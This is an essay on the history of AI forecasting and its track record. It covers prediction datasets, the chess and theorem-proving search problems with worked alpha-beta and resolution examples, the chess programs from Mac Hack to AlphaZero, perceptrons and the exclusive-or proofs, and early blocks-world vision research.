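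Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent) placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI and that expert forecasts resembled past failures. They also tested the popular theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

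Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not who was an expert. One category, "expert authority", apparently covered both experts who gave a date without further justification and non-experts who relied on experts. It contained 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed expert group, and Sotala agreed that they must have misread the column.

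An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted researchers, such as Darrach, counted as an expert. I. J. Good and several others were in both groups because they gave reasons for their dates only some of the time.

Armstrong then gave figures for four groups that Grace and her colleagues had identified by occupation. "AGI researchers" work directly on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

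| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't show which group is right, since AGI researchers may know more than the others, or people who think human-level AI is close may be more likely to work on it. The error also doesn't affect the original finding that, across all groups, 34 of the 95 predictions gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, so the joke that AI is always twenty years away has some basis.

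AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after researchers removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and added a few that were missing. Six dated from before 1980, and all six expected human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of being below the median, the probability that all six would be is (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 per cent. The published forecasts of AI's founders therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later ones.

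But six predictions are very few, and people who make public statements are not typical. Where AI Impacts could compare public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates about a decade later. In the original collection, Michie's poll had the same weight as one person's statement. It also appeared twice by accident, because somebody had entered the reprint separately.

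Muehlhauser found that the later predictions were not very diverse either. Eighteen of the 65 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them through the same mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists. MIRI was part of the futurists' social network, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a different set of predictions.

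### Whether the early failures discredit later forecasts

Simon and Minsky are still the standard examples for anyone who wants to dismiss a forecast that human-level AI is near. Put as an argument, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Early AI researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades at most, and were wrong.
2. They were wrong because of a lasting tendency among AI forecasters to expect too much.
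3. Today's forecasters have the same tendency.
4. Their dates are therefore probably too early.

The best-known forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive were wrong, but not all early researchers shared them. Shannon doubted them in 1961, and by 1972 most of the researchers in Michie's poll expected such machines to take a long time. Nobody polled researchers in 1960, so the optimists may have been a majority then. The surviving forecasts can't show whether they were, because they come from the people most eager to make forecasts.

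The errors have several possible causes, and not all of them would make later forecasts too early. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting a human-level machine in 1960 had neither advantage. This is a good reason to expect large errors, but they could be in either direction.

Some of the errors came from particular beliefs. McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, wrote that the first generation of researchers thought explaining great chess would take them to the core of human intellect. This mistaken belief made chess programs look like progress towards the rest of human intellect. A modern forecaster who doesn't share it will not repeat that error.

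Enthusiasm and self-interest are more likely to be lasting causes. People who expect great things from AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most confident of them are more likely to announce dates. Both effects would make public forecasts too early, whether in 1960 or in 2026. They would affect polls less, because cautious researchers answer those too, and would hardly affect forecasters from outside the field.

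Recent results largely fit this pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Their predictions for the next six months usually took between six and 18 months to come true.

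Some of the misses were large:

- In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast. The best result was already 53 per cent at the end of 2025.
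- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The figure had passed that by July, when it was $100 billion.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

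Some forecasts about mathematics were not so far off. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Simon's forecast had twenty years to run, whereas these later forecasters adjusted theirs as evidence came in. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected more from AI in the spring of 2026 than they had nine months earlier.

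Bold public forecasts have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and by September 2026 it had marked four of the five settled ones as missed. The misses included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five cases prove little, especially when chosen for their loudness, but here, as with the early forecasts, the most famous predictions are not a fair sample of what people in the field believe.

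Todd's results are also limited because he covered 18 months and asked mostly about test scores and revenue, which are easier to predict than the arrival of a human-level machine. The questions were not independent either, since one period of unexpectedly fast progress could make many forecasts too low at once. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

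Long forecasts are also difficult because of what Armstrong and Sotala describe as the difference between "grind" and "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Minsky pointed out in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than two years before, as though continuing the same kind of work would be enough. McCarthy admitted that it would not be when he asked for 1.7 Einsteins. Todd's forecasts likewise assumed that the existing methods of improving AI would keep working, and so far they have. If human-level AI needs a different kind of idea, progress over the last 18 months is of little use in predicting when it will come.

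The early failures are a reason to allow for large errors and to be wary of confident dates from people with something to sell, but they don't justify moving every forecast later by a fixed amount. Simon and Newell gave computers ten years to win the world chess championship, and it took forty. Multiplying all AI forecasts by four to correct for such errors would have made Todd's forecast worse. He expected models to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and the correction would have moved that date to the 2040s, but models were within three points of that score a year after he made the forecast.

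## Why search defeated the early programs

Simon and Newell's chess forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten, mainly because of the size of the search tree. A chess program chooses a move by trying each of its legal moves, then each of the opponent's replies, and so on to a chosen depth, measured in plies. One ply is a move by one player. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35 moves per position, so a search *d* plies deep ends in about 35<sup>*d*</sup> positions. That is 1,225 positions at two plies, 1.5 million at four, 1.8 billion at six and 2.3 trillion at eight. At a million positions a second, far beyond any computer of the 1960s, an eight-ply search would take 26 days for a single move. Searching to the end of a game of forty moves by each player, or 80 plies, would produce about 10<sup>123</sup> final positions.

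Since no program can search that far, it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. It does this with a formula called the evaluation function, which typically counts a pawn as 1, a knight as about 3 and a queen as about 9, then adjusts the total for factors such as king safety. The program works back from these scores to the current position, picking the highest-scoring move at each of its own turns and assuming the opponent will pick the lowest.

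### Pruning the chess tree

A program can skip much of the tree and still choose the same move. Suppose it has three possible moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluation function gives these scores, with high scores good for the program:

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 6, 7 | 2 |
| C | 1, 8, 4 | 1 |

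The opponent would answer A with the reply that scores lowest, so A is worth 3. The program then tries B, where the first reply scores only 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less, so the program drops it without checking the other replies. It drops C after one reply too, having evaluated five positions instead of nine. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after two limits that the program updates as it searches: alpha, the score the program is already guaranteed, and beta, the most that the opponent has to allow.

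The saving depends on trying good moves first. In the order C, B, A, the program would have to evaluate all nine positions, because each move is better than the one before. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that the best possible order leaves 2 × 35<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 end positions for chess at an even depth *d*. The exponent is *d*/2 instead of *d* because one strong reply is enough to reject a bad move, although the program still has to check every reply to a good one.

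| Depth in plies | Full search | Best case with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

For the same amount of work, a program with ideal pruning can search almost twice as deep. But the growth is still exponential. Each extra ply multiplies the work by 35 without pruning, and by √35, or about 5.9, with ideal pruning. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a figure of about 6 for programs that order their moves well. A computer a thousand times as fast therefore gains surprisingly little:

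- without pruning, log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9 plies, or about one more move by each player;
- with ideal pruning, log 1,000 / log 5.9 ≈ 3.9 plies, or about two more moves by each player.

People reject bad moves in much the same way, but McCarthy later observed that early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, missed the idea. He thought people were "not very good at identifying the heuristics we ourselves use" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*).

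Pruning also does nothing about events just beyond the depth limit. In one of Marsland's examples, a white bishop is about to win Black's queen, and Black can only delay the loss by putting pawns in the bishop's way. Each pawn uses up two plies, one for the pawn's move and one for its capture. After eight plies, Black has lost four pawns and still has the queen, so a program that stops there scores the queen as saved. It may then give up the pawns and still lose the queen. Programmers reduced this problem, called the horizon effect, by searching captures and other forcing moves more deeply than quiet ones.

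### Resolution and the growth of proofs

Theorem provers faced the same explosion. In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule that could replace the several methods of a program such as the Logic Theorist. It works on clauses, which are lists of statements, at least one of which must be true. From "A or B" and "not-A or C", it derives "B or C", because B must be true if A is false, and C must be true if A is true.

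To prove a theorem, the program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. For example, it can prove "wet" from the facts "if rain then wet" and "rain". The first fact, written as a clause, is "not-rain or wet". The program then adds the clause "not-wet", the opposite of the theorem. Resolving "not-rain or wet" with "rain" gives "wet", and resolving that with "not-wet" leaves an empty clause, which is the contradiction. Robinson's rule also handles general statements, such as "every man is mortal", by filling in their variables.

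If a theorem follows from the axioms, a systematic resolution search will eventually find the contradiction that proves it, but this may take a very long time. A program that starts with 20 clauses, tries every pair once and gets a new clause from one pair in five will have 58 clauses after one round, 351 after two, about 12,300 after three and about 15 million after four. Nearly all of them follow from the axioms but have no bearing on the theorem. If the theorem does not follow from the axioms, the search may never end, and no general method can always determine when the program should give up.

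In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon complained that researchers in this tradition had resisted heuristics that might sacrifice the guarantee. The researchers looked for ways to be selective only when the explosion had "continually incapacitated" their programs. One way was the set-of-support strategy, which uses only pairs of clauses in which at least one comes from the denial of the theorem. The program then works backwards from its goal, as the Logic Theorist had done, instead of combining axioms with each other. But Newell and Simon thought such methods "only postponed" the explosion because, except in very orderly problems, a heuristic does not lower the branching factor all the way to one.

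In his 1973 survey, Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment. McCarthy replied that researchers had recognised it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He was right about the history, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had given the Logic Theorist its heuristics to avoid an exhaustive search. But the reply doesn't excuse the forecasts. Because the founders knew that the difficulty grew exponentially, they had good reason to doubt that success on small problems would soon carry over to large ones, but they overestimated how much their heuristics would reduce the explosion.

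### What NP-completeness added

In 1971 and 1972, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp described this difficulty mathematically. They studied problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if hard to find. For example, given a set of clauses like those above, is there a way to make each statement true or false so that every clause holds? With 50 statements there are 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.1 quadrillion, combinations to try, but a computer can check any one of them in a single pass through the clauses.

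Computer scientists call the class of such easily checked problems NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into the problem about clauses. Karp then extended the result to 21 problems, including some in scheduling and route-finding. A fast method for any one of these "NP-complete" problems would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

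These results meant that a shortcut that always worked on one NP-complete problem would also solve thousands of others on which people had failed, so researchers could no longer hope to find a separate trick for each hard problem. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that this dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs in AI, and that progress came slowly, through methods that worked only in some cases. Neither Simon in 1957 nor Minsky in 1967 could have known of these results when making their forecasts.

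They also prove less than people sometimes suppose. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, so that no fast method exists, but nobody had proved this by June 2026, when the blog Computational Complexity published *Respect the P v NP Problem*. Even a proof would mean only that every method is slow on some cases as problems get larger. The cases people want to solve may be much easier. Programs now routinely solve industrial versions of the clause problem that contain hundreds of thousands of statements. The blog post argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits that people once expected from a proof that P equals NP.

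Board games illustrate the gap between theory and practice. Mathematicians have shown that chess and checkers on boards of any size, under some versions of the rules, require exponential time. But as Regan points out, results about ever larger boards do not determine how hard the game is on an eight-by-eight board. In 2007 researchers proved by computer that ordinary checkers is a draw with perfect play. A chess program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat the champion. If NP-completeness ruled out machines that could plan, prove theorems or play well, it would also rule out people who could.

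### Chess programs from 1958 to 1978

Chess has a numerical scale of skill, the Elo rating, so it is possible to say fairly precisely how far the programs were from Simon and Newell's goal. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

of the available points. An equal player should score half, and one rated 200 points lower about 24 per cent. A master has at least 2200, a grandmaster usually 2500 or more.

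When Simon and Newell made their forecast, their team was still developing its chess program. The version that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 considered only moves that served particular goals, such as controlling the centre. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later built chess machines, laughed when he read about it. In an appraisal reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he recalled that the program had never played a tournament game and showed "rather serious weaknesses" in the games it did play. When he later asked Simon about the forecast, Simon defended it as a way to galvanise the field. That may have been useful, but it is no reason to think ten years was a sensible estimate.

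The best program at the end of the ten years was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. It had about fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of chess. According to *MacHack Attack*, a chess.com article, it limited its search by examining 15 moves at each of the first two plies and nine at each of the next two, so a five-ply search had 127,575 lines, about a four-hundredth of the full number. It entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in January 1967 and beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later that year. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives its rating as 1400, the level of a good high-school player.

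Bobby Fischer, who became world champion in 1972, reached a rating of 2785. By the formula, a player rated 1400 would score about one point in 2,900 games against him. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but the forecast was clearly far from coming true.

A second ten-year forecast followed almost at once. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, describe how David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy said that a computer would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that he was wrong, and Michie took half of McCarthy's side. Other researchers joined later. In his 1974 reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that he would be disappointed to lose his £250, "though not extremely surprised".

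Levy did not think any program worth a formal challenge until 1977. He played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program running on a powerful Control Data mainframe. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, taking the match 3½ to 1½. The program's score of 30 per cent against a player rated 2380, as Levy had been in the early 1970s, corresponds to a rating of about 2230, although five games are too few for a reliable estimate. McCarthy lost his bet, but the best programs had gained perhaps 800 rating points in eleven years.

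Levy was a worse forecaster than his bet suggests. PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, quotes a 1973 passage in which he expected to win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He also guessed that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and thought an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book".

### The road to Deep Blue

By the early 1980s two programs, Belle and Cray Blitz, had ratings above 2200. Berliner's Hitech passed 2400, the rating required of an International Master, in 1988. That same year Deep Thought, developed by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, and it later earned a rating of 2552. Levy lost to it 4–0 in 1989. He had not competed seriously for more than ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but Deep Thought's rating was well above his old one. Levy's forecast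 of an extra ten years was therefore roughly right, but his forecast about the International Master was off by about twelve years.

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team and built a successor, Deep Blue. Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. It did not win the official title, but Simon and Newell's forecast had allowed for rules that barred a computer from competing.

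Regan has also estimated the players' strength by comparing their moves with those a stronger program would choose. On this measure Deep Blue played at about 2850 in 1997 and Kasparov at only 2585. The margins of error are large, around 200 points either way, but Kasparov probably played well below his best. That makes Deep Blue's win slightly less impressive, but it hardly affects when the forecast came true, because programs on ordinary computers were playing at championship level within a few years. In 2009 one running on a pocket device scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament.

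### Why chess took thirty years longer than Simon expected

The simplest explanation for the delay is that computers were too slow. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's creators, tested this by making the program play against itself at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points. If that had held from Mac Hack's 1400 to Fischer's 2785, a program would have needed about seven more plies. Each ply multiplied the computing needed by 5.9, so seven would have required about 250,000 times as much, or 18 doublings. That would have taken 27 years if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, or 36 if they doubled every two years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years after Mac Hack's first tournament.

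The calculation is too crude to expect so close a match. In later experiments, Thompson found smaller gains beyond seven plies, and programs also improved in ways unrelated to speed. Nobody had his figures in 1957. Still, the calculation makes it very hard to believe that faster computers alone could have produced a champion by 1967.

Another explanation is that programmers spent too long on selective search. Grandmasters seldom consider more than about a hundred positions before a move, and Newell and Simon wanted programs to be selective in the same way. But a program that discards most moves early will sometimes discard the best one. McCarthy noted in 1974 that when a chess program made a mistake, it was usually because it had not examined a line of play, and less often because it had misjudged a final position.

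Chess 3.6, David Slate and Larry Atkin's program at Northwestern, searched only the moves that looked best. It had won the American computer chess championship three times in a row, but Slate and Atkin thought it had been lucky and expected it eventually to make "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders", as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them. In 1973 they rewrote it to examine every move to a fixed depth. This was "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", but Chess 4.0 won the next championship within months, and its successors dominated computer chess for the rest of the decade.

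Newell and Simon drew the opposite lesson from the same period. In their 1975 lecture, they said that nothing in theory ruled out good chess by brute force, but that experience had made it a "much less promising direction" than it once was. Their forecast for chess came true largely through brute force, despite their advice against it.

The fifteen years of work on selective programs still had value. On the slow computers of the 1960s, a search of every move would have ended after very few plies, and Greenblatt's shortcuts were a reasonable way to search deeper. Selective search also came back later in a safer form. Modern programs examine every move, but search the less promising ones less deeply. They also stop searching a position if the opponent could move twice in a row and still be losing. These methods can occasionally miss something, but Regan reports that they bring the effective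 branching factor below two. At that rate, a computer a thousand times as fast gains about ten plies instead of four.

The third possibility is that the programs lacked chess knowledge. McCarthy thought in 1974 that better tree search would not be enough for master-level play, and that a program would also have to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas" and probably divide a position into smaller problems. Specialists still disagreed about this in 1990. Berliner and his colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's designers predicted that a program searching 14 or 15 plies, and further along important lines, would reach a rating of 3400, far above any human player.

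Deep Blue's results fell between the two predictions. Its evaluation function contained a great deal of chess knowledge, and its designers put much of their work into special hardware to keep it fast. But it evaluated enormous numbers of positions by adding up scores for a long list of features that people had chosen, which was nothing like the general understanding of chess ideas that McCarthy described.

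Slow hardware therefore seems to have been the main cause of the delay, but not the only one. In 2014 a chess program running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast. The experiment shows that a decade of work on search and evaluation can improve a program more than a fiftyfold increase in speed. But those ten years came after Deep Blue, so it can't show how much improvements in programming contributed before 1997.

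### Learned evaluation and smaller searches

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess from the rules alone. For each position, its neural network estimated who would win and gave each legal move a probability. The search concentrated on the moves with high probabilities and went back to less likely ones when the first choices turned out badly. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself. After each batch, training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the moves the search had favored.

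This made the search far more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. In a 100-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. Some critics argued that Stockfish would have done better on other hardware, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

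Newell and Simon were right that knowledge could replace a great deal of search. They expected people to supply most of that knowledge, but AlphaZero's network acquired it through practice. Even so, AlphaZero examined hundreds of times as many positions in one second as a grandmaster considers when choosing a move.

Stockfish later adopted a neural network too, using it to evaluate positions while keeping its alpha-beta search. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) describes this version as stronger than the one with a hand-written evaluation. The network is small enough to run quickly, so Stockfish can still search millions of positions a second.

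## Why machine vision was harder than expected

Machine vision progressed much more slowly than researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected. A vision program has to work out what objects produced the thousands of brightness readings it receives from a camera, whereas a chess program starts with an exact list of the pieces and their squares.

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced in Washington that it was funding the perceptron, a network of simulated neurons designed by Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The New York Times called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the demonstration was a simulation on an IBM 704. In 100 trials with squares on the left or right of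 a field, it gave the correct side 97 times. This task is easier than it sounds because a machine can compare the amount of light on each side without detecting a square.

Rosenblatt complained that reporters had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but his own claims were also large. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote in his laboratory's magazine that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and that later versions might translate speech or explore space as "robot passengers". He expected that within a year a working model would sort an unfamiliar environment into meaningful classes without human training. But he gave no date for the grander uses and warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future".

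### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's group finished its first purpose-built machine, the Mark 1, around the end of the 1950s. It filled a room and had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, along with 512 association units and eight response units. Random wiring connected each association unit to no more than 40 sensors. A unit fired if the sum of its incoming signals reached its threshold. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the response units. Electric motors adjusted these weights by turning dials.

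After each picture, the trainer compared the machine's answer with the correct one and applied this rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight + *r*(*t* − *o*)*v*

Here *t* is the correct output, *o* is the actual output, and *v* is the signal on that connection, all either 0 or 1. The number *r* sets the size of each correction. If the output is correct, *t* − *o* is zero and the weights don't change. If the unit should have fired but did not, the rule raises the weights of the active connections, and if it fired when it should not have, the rule lowers them.

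A unit with a weight of 0.6 on each of its two inputs and a threshold of 1 fires only when both are on. To teach it to fire when either is on, the trainer shows it the first input alone. The sum is 0.6, the unit stays silent, and with *r* = 0.3 the weight rises to 0.9. The same happens to the other weight when the second input appears alone. After another round both weights are 1.2, and the unit answers every case correctly. (In practice the rule can adjust the threshold too.)

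In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that the perceptron's learning procedure always finds weights that give the right answers, provided that such weights exist and every example keeps being shown. The theorem created considerable excitement, but it does not establish whether such weights exist.

### Exclusive-or and the 1969 proofs

For some simple tasks they do not. "Exclusive-or" means that exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the threshold is *θ*, a single unit would have to meet four conditions:

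| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 < *θ* |
| (1, 0) | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *θ* |
| (0, 1) | 1 | *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *θ* |
| (1, 1) | 0 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> < *θ* |

The middle two conditions make *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> at least 2*θ*, which is more than *θ* because *θ* is positive. This contradicts the last condition. Plotted on a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the two that should give 1 are at opposite corners. A unit of this kind can fire only for points on one side of a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

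Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it sends the output a strong negative signal that cancels theirs. Neural network researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no rule for training intermediate units, because the trainer knows what the final output should be but not what an intermediate unit should do.

Later summaries often reduce *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, to this example. Their main results were about larger machines like Rosenblatt's, which had association units and could therefore compute exclusive-or for two sensors. Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine could do if each association unit received signals from only a small part of the picture. They thought a network was interesting only if it combined many simple, local observations.

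Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine parity, meaning whether the number of active sensors is odd, only if at least one association unit has a connection from every sensor. On the Mark 1, that unit would have needed 400 connections, ten times the maximum. They also tested connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. The number of connections this requires keeps growing as the retina gets larger.

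When each unit covers only a small circle, the proof that the machine cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece resembles the proof for exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert drew four long figures that differed only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins them, so each change must push the machine's total over the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so making both changes must push the total higher still. But the figure with both changes is in two pieces again, and the machine wrongly classifies it as one piece.

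David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either, and that Rosenblatt would have been content to match human perception. This is a reasonable defence against those two tests, but it doesn't address a more ordinary weakness that Rosenblatt himself had described. For the perceptron, the similarity of two pictures depended on how much they overlapped on the retina. After learning a square on the left, it could not recognise one on the right if the two shared no sensors. Rosenblatt also listed separating a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

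Minsky and Papert began work on their book *Perceptrons* in about 1963, partly because they thought that perceptrons were taking money and effort from better research. Olazaran shows that the neural network projects were in trouble by the middle of the decade, so the book completed a decline that had already begun. Its theorems still hold, but Minsky and Papert also conjectured that extending perceptrons to several trained layers would probably be "sterile", and they were badly wrong.

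### A summer for vision

While working on those proofs, Papert also planned a vision system that did not use a perceptron. His MIT memo of 7 July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), divided the work among about ten people, including Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the chess program Mac Hack. They were to build "a significant part of a visual system". The programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects.

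The timetable was short:

- By the end of July, the system was to analyse balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with plain faces and a plain background.
- In August, it was to handle patterned surfaces and complicated backgrounds. Papert's examples were a cigarette pack with writing on it and a cylindrical battery. Tools and cups would come after that.

MIT's memo on the summer vision project is more modest than the popular story, in which MIT planned to solve vision in one summer. It describes the project partly as a way to use summer workers effectively. Even so, its goals for August were wildly optimistic. Leslie Lamport, one of the programmers, later wrote that *Summer Vision Programs*, the document describing his work that summer, was "of no technical interest". At the end of the decade, MIT students were still writing theses on how to find the straight edges of plain blocks.

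### From edges to solid blocks

Researchers concentrated on blocks because flat faces and straight edges simplified the geometry. The blocks world was a micro-world, a small artificial domain about which a program can have all the relevant facts. A typical program first looked for sudden changes in brightness. If five neighbouring points have brightness values of 80, 81, 79, 31 and 30, there is probably an edge between the third and the fourth. The program joined these edge points into lines, and a second program interpreted the resulting drawing.

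Lawrence Roberts built the first complete system of this kind at MIT, in his thesis *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). *Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems* (Mackworth, 1976) explains how it worked. The program had three models that it could stretch, turn and join: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It searched the drawing for an arrangement of lines that fitted one of the models. It then paired at least four corners of the model with points in the picture and calculated the position that would produce that view. If the fit was good, it deleted the lines that the model accounted for and started on the rest. To find the distance, it assumed that every object rested on something.

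Adolfo Guzman's program SEE (1968) used no object models. It started from a finished line drawing and used the junctions where lines met to decide which regions belonged to the same block. Three lines meeting in a Y, for example, usually show the corner of one block, so the program linked the three regions around it. It then grouped regions with enough links into one object. But Guzman had to keep adding rules for exceptions. SEE tended to treat holes as separate objects, and it accepted drawings of solids that could not exist.

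Mackworth traced these errors to a failure to consider what each line represented. In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain independently classified the possibilities. A line can be an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds inwards, or the outline of a surface that hides something behind it. An outline has two possible labels, depending on which side the surface is on, so there are four labels in all. Three lines meeting in a Y could have 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 combinations of labels, but only five of them can occur where three flat surfaces meet.

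David Waltz extended the method to shadows in his MIT thesis, *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972). With the extra kinds of line, a Y junction alone had almost 3,000 possible labellings. Waltz expected to need a tree search, so he wrote a filter to shorten each junction's list of labellings first. If the junction at one end of a line allows it to be a shadow or an outward edge, and the junction at the other end allows a shadow or an inward edge, the line must be a shadow. The filter deletes every labelling at either junction that gives the line a different label. These deletions may rule out labels on neighbouring lines, so the filter repeats the process until nothing changes.

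Waltz was "amazed" when the filter alone found a single label for every line in the first few scenes he tried. In harder scenes, it left a few lines with more than one possible label, including some that he could not settle himself. Here, adding knowledge had largely removed the combinatorial explosion that caused other programs to fail.

The thesis began with "a reasonably good line drawing", but getting one from a photograph was the harder part of the job. On Papert's cigarette pack, the printing causes sharp changes in brightness, while the corner between two white faces may cause almost none. A program that ignores small changes misses the corner, but if it accepts them, it also picks up the printing, the grain of the table and every smudge. A shadow adds a strong line where no object ends. In a cluttered scene, objects hide the junctions that the later programs depended on, and a crumpled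 cloth has no fixed list of junctions.

Knowledge of objects could help a program decide which lines in an image mattered, but the program needed those lines to recognise the objects. Gilbert Falk's INTERPRET (1972) could handle a few missing lines because it had only nine possible objects, all of known size, and nobody could make such a list for an ordinary kitchen.

Machines did better when people controlled what the machines looked at. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), James Lighthill found good progress in reading printed characters but called handwriting "incomparably more difficult".

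### Shakey, Freddy and the Stanford Cart

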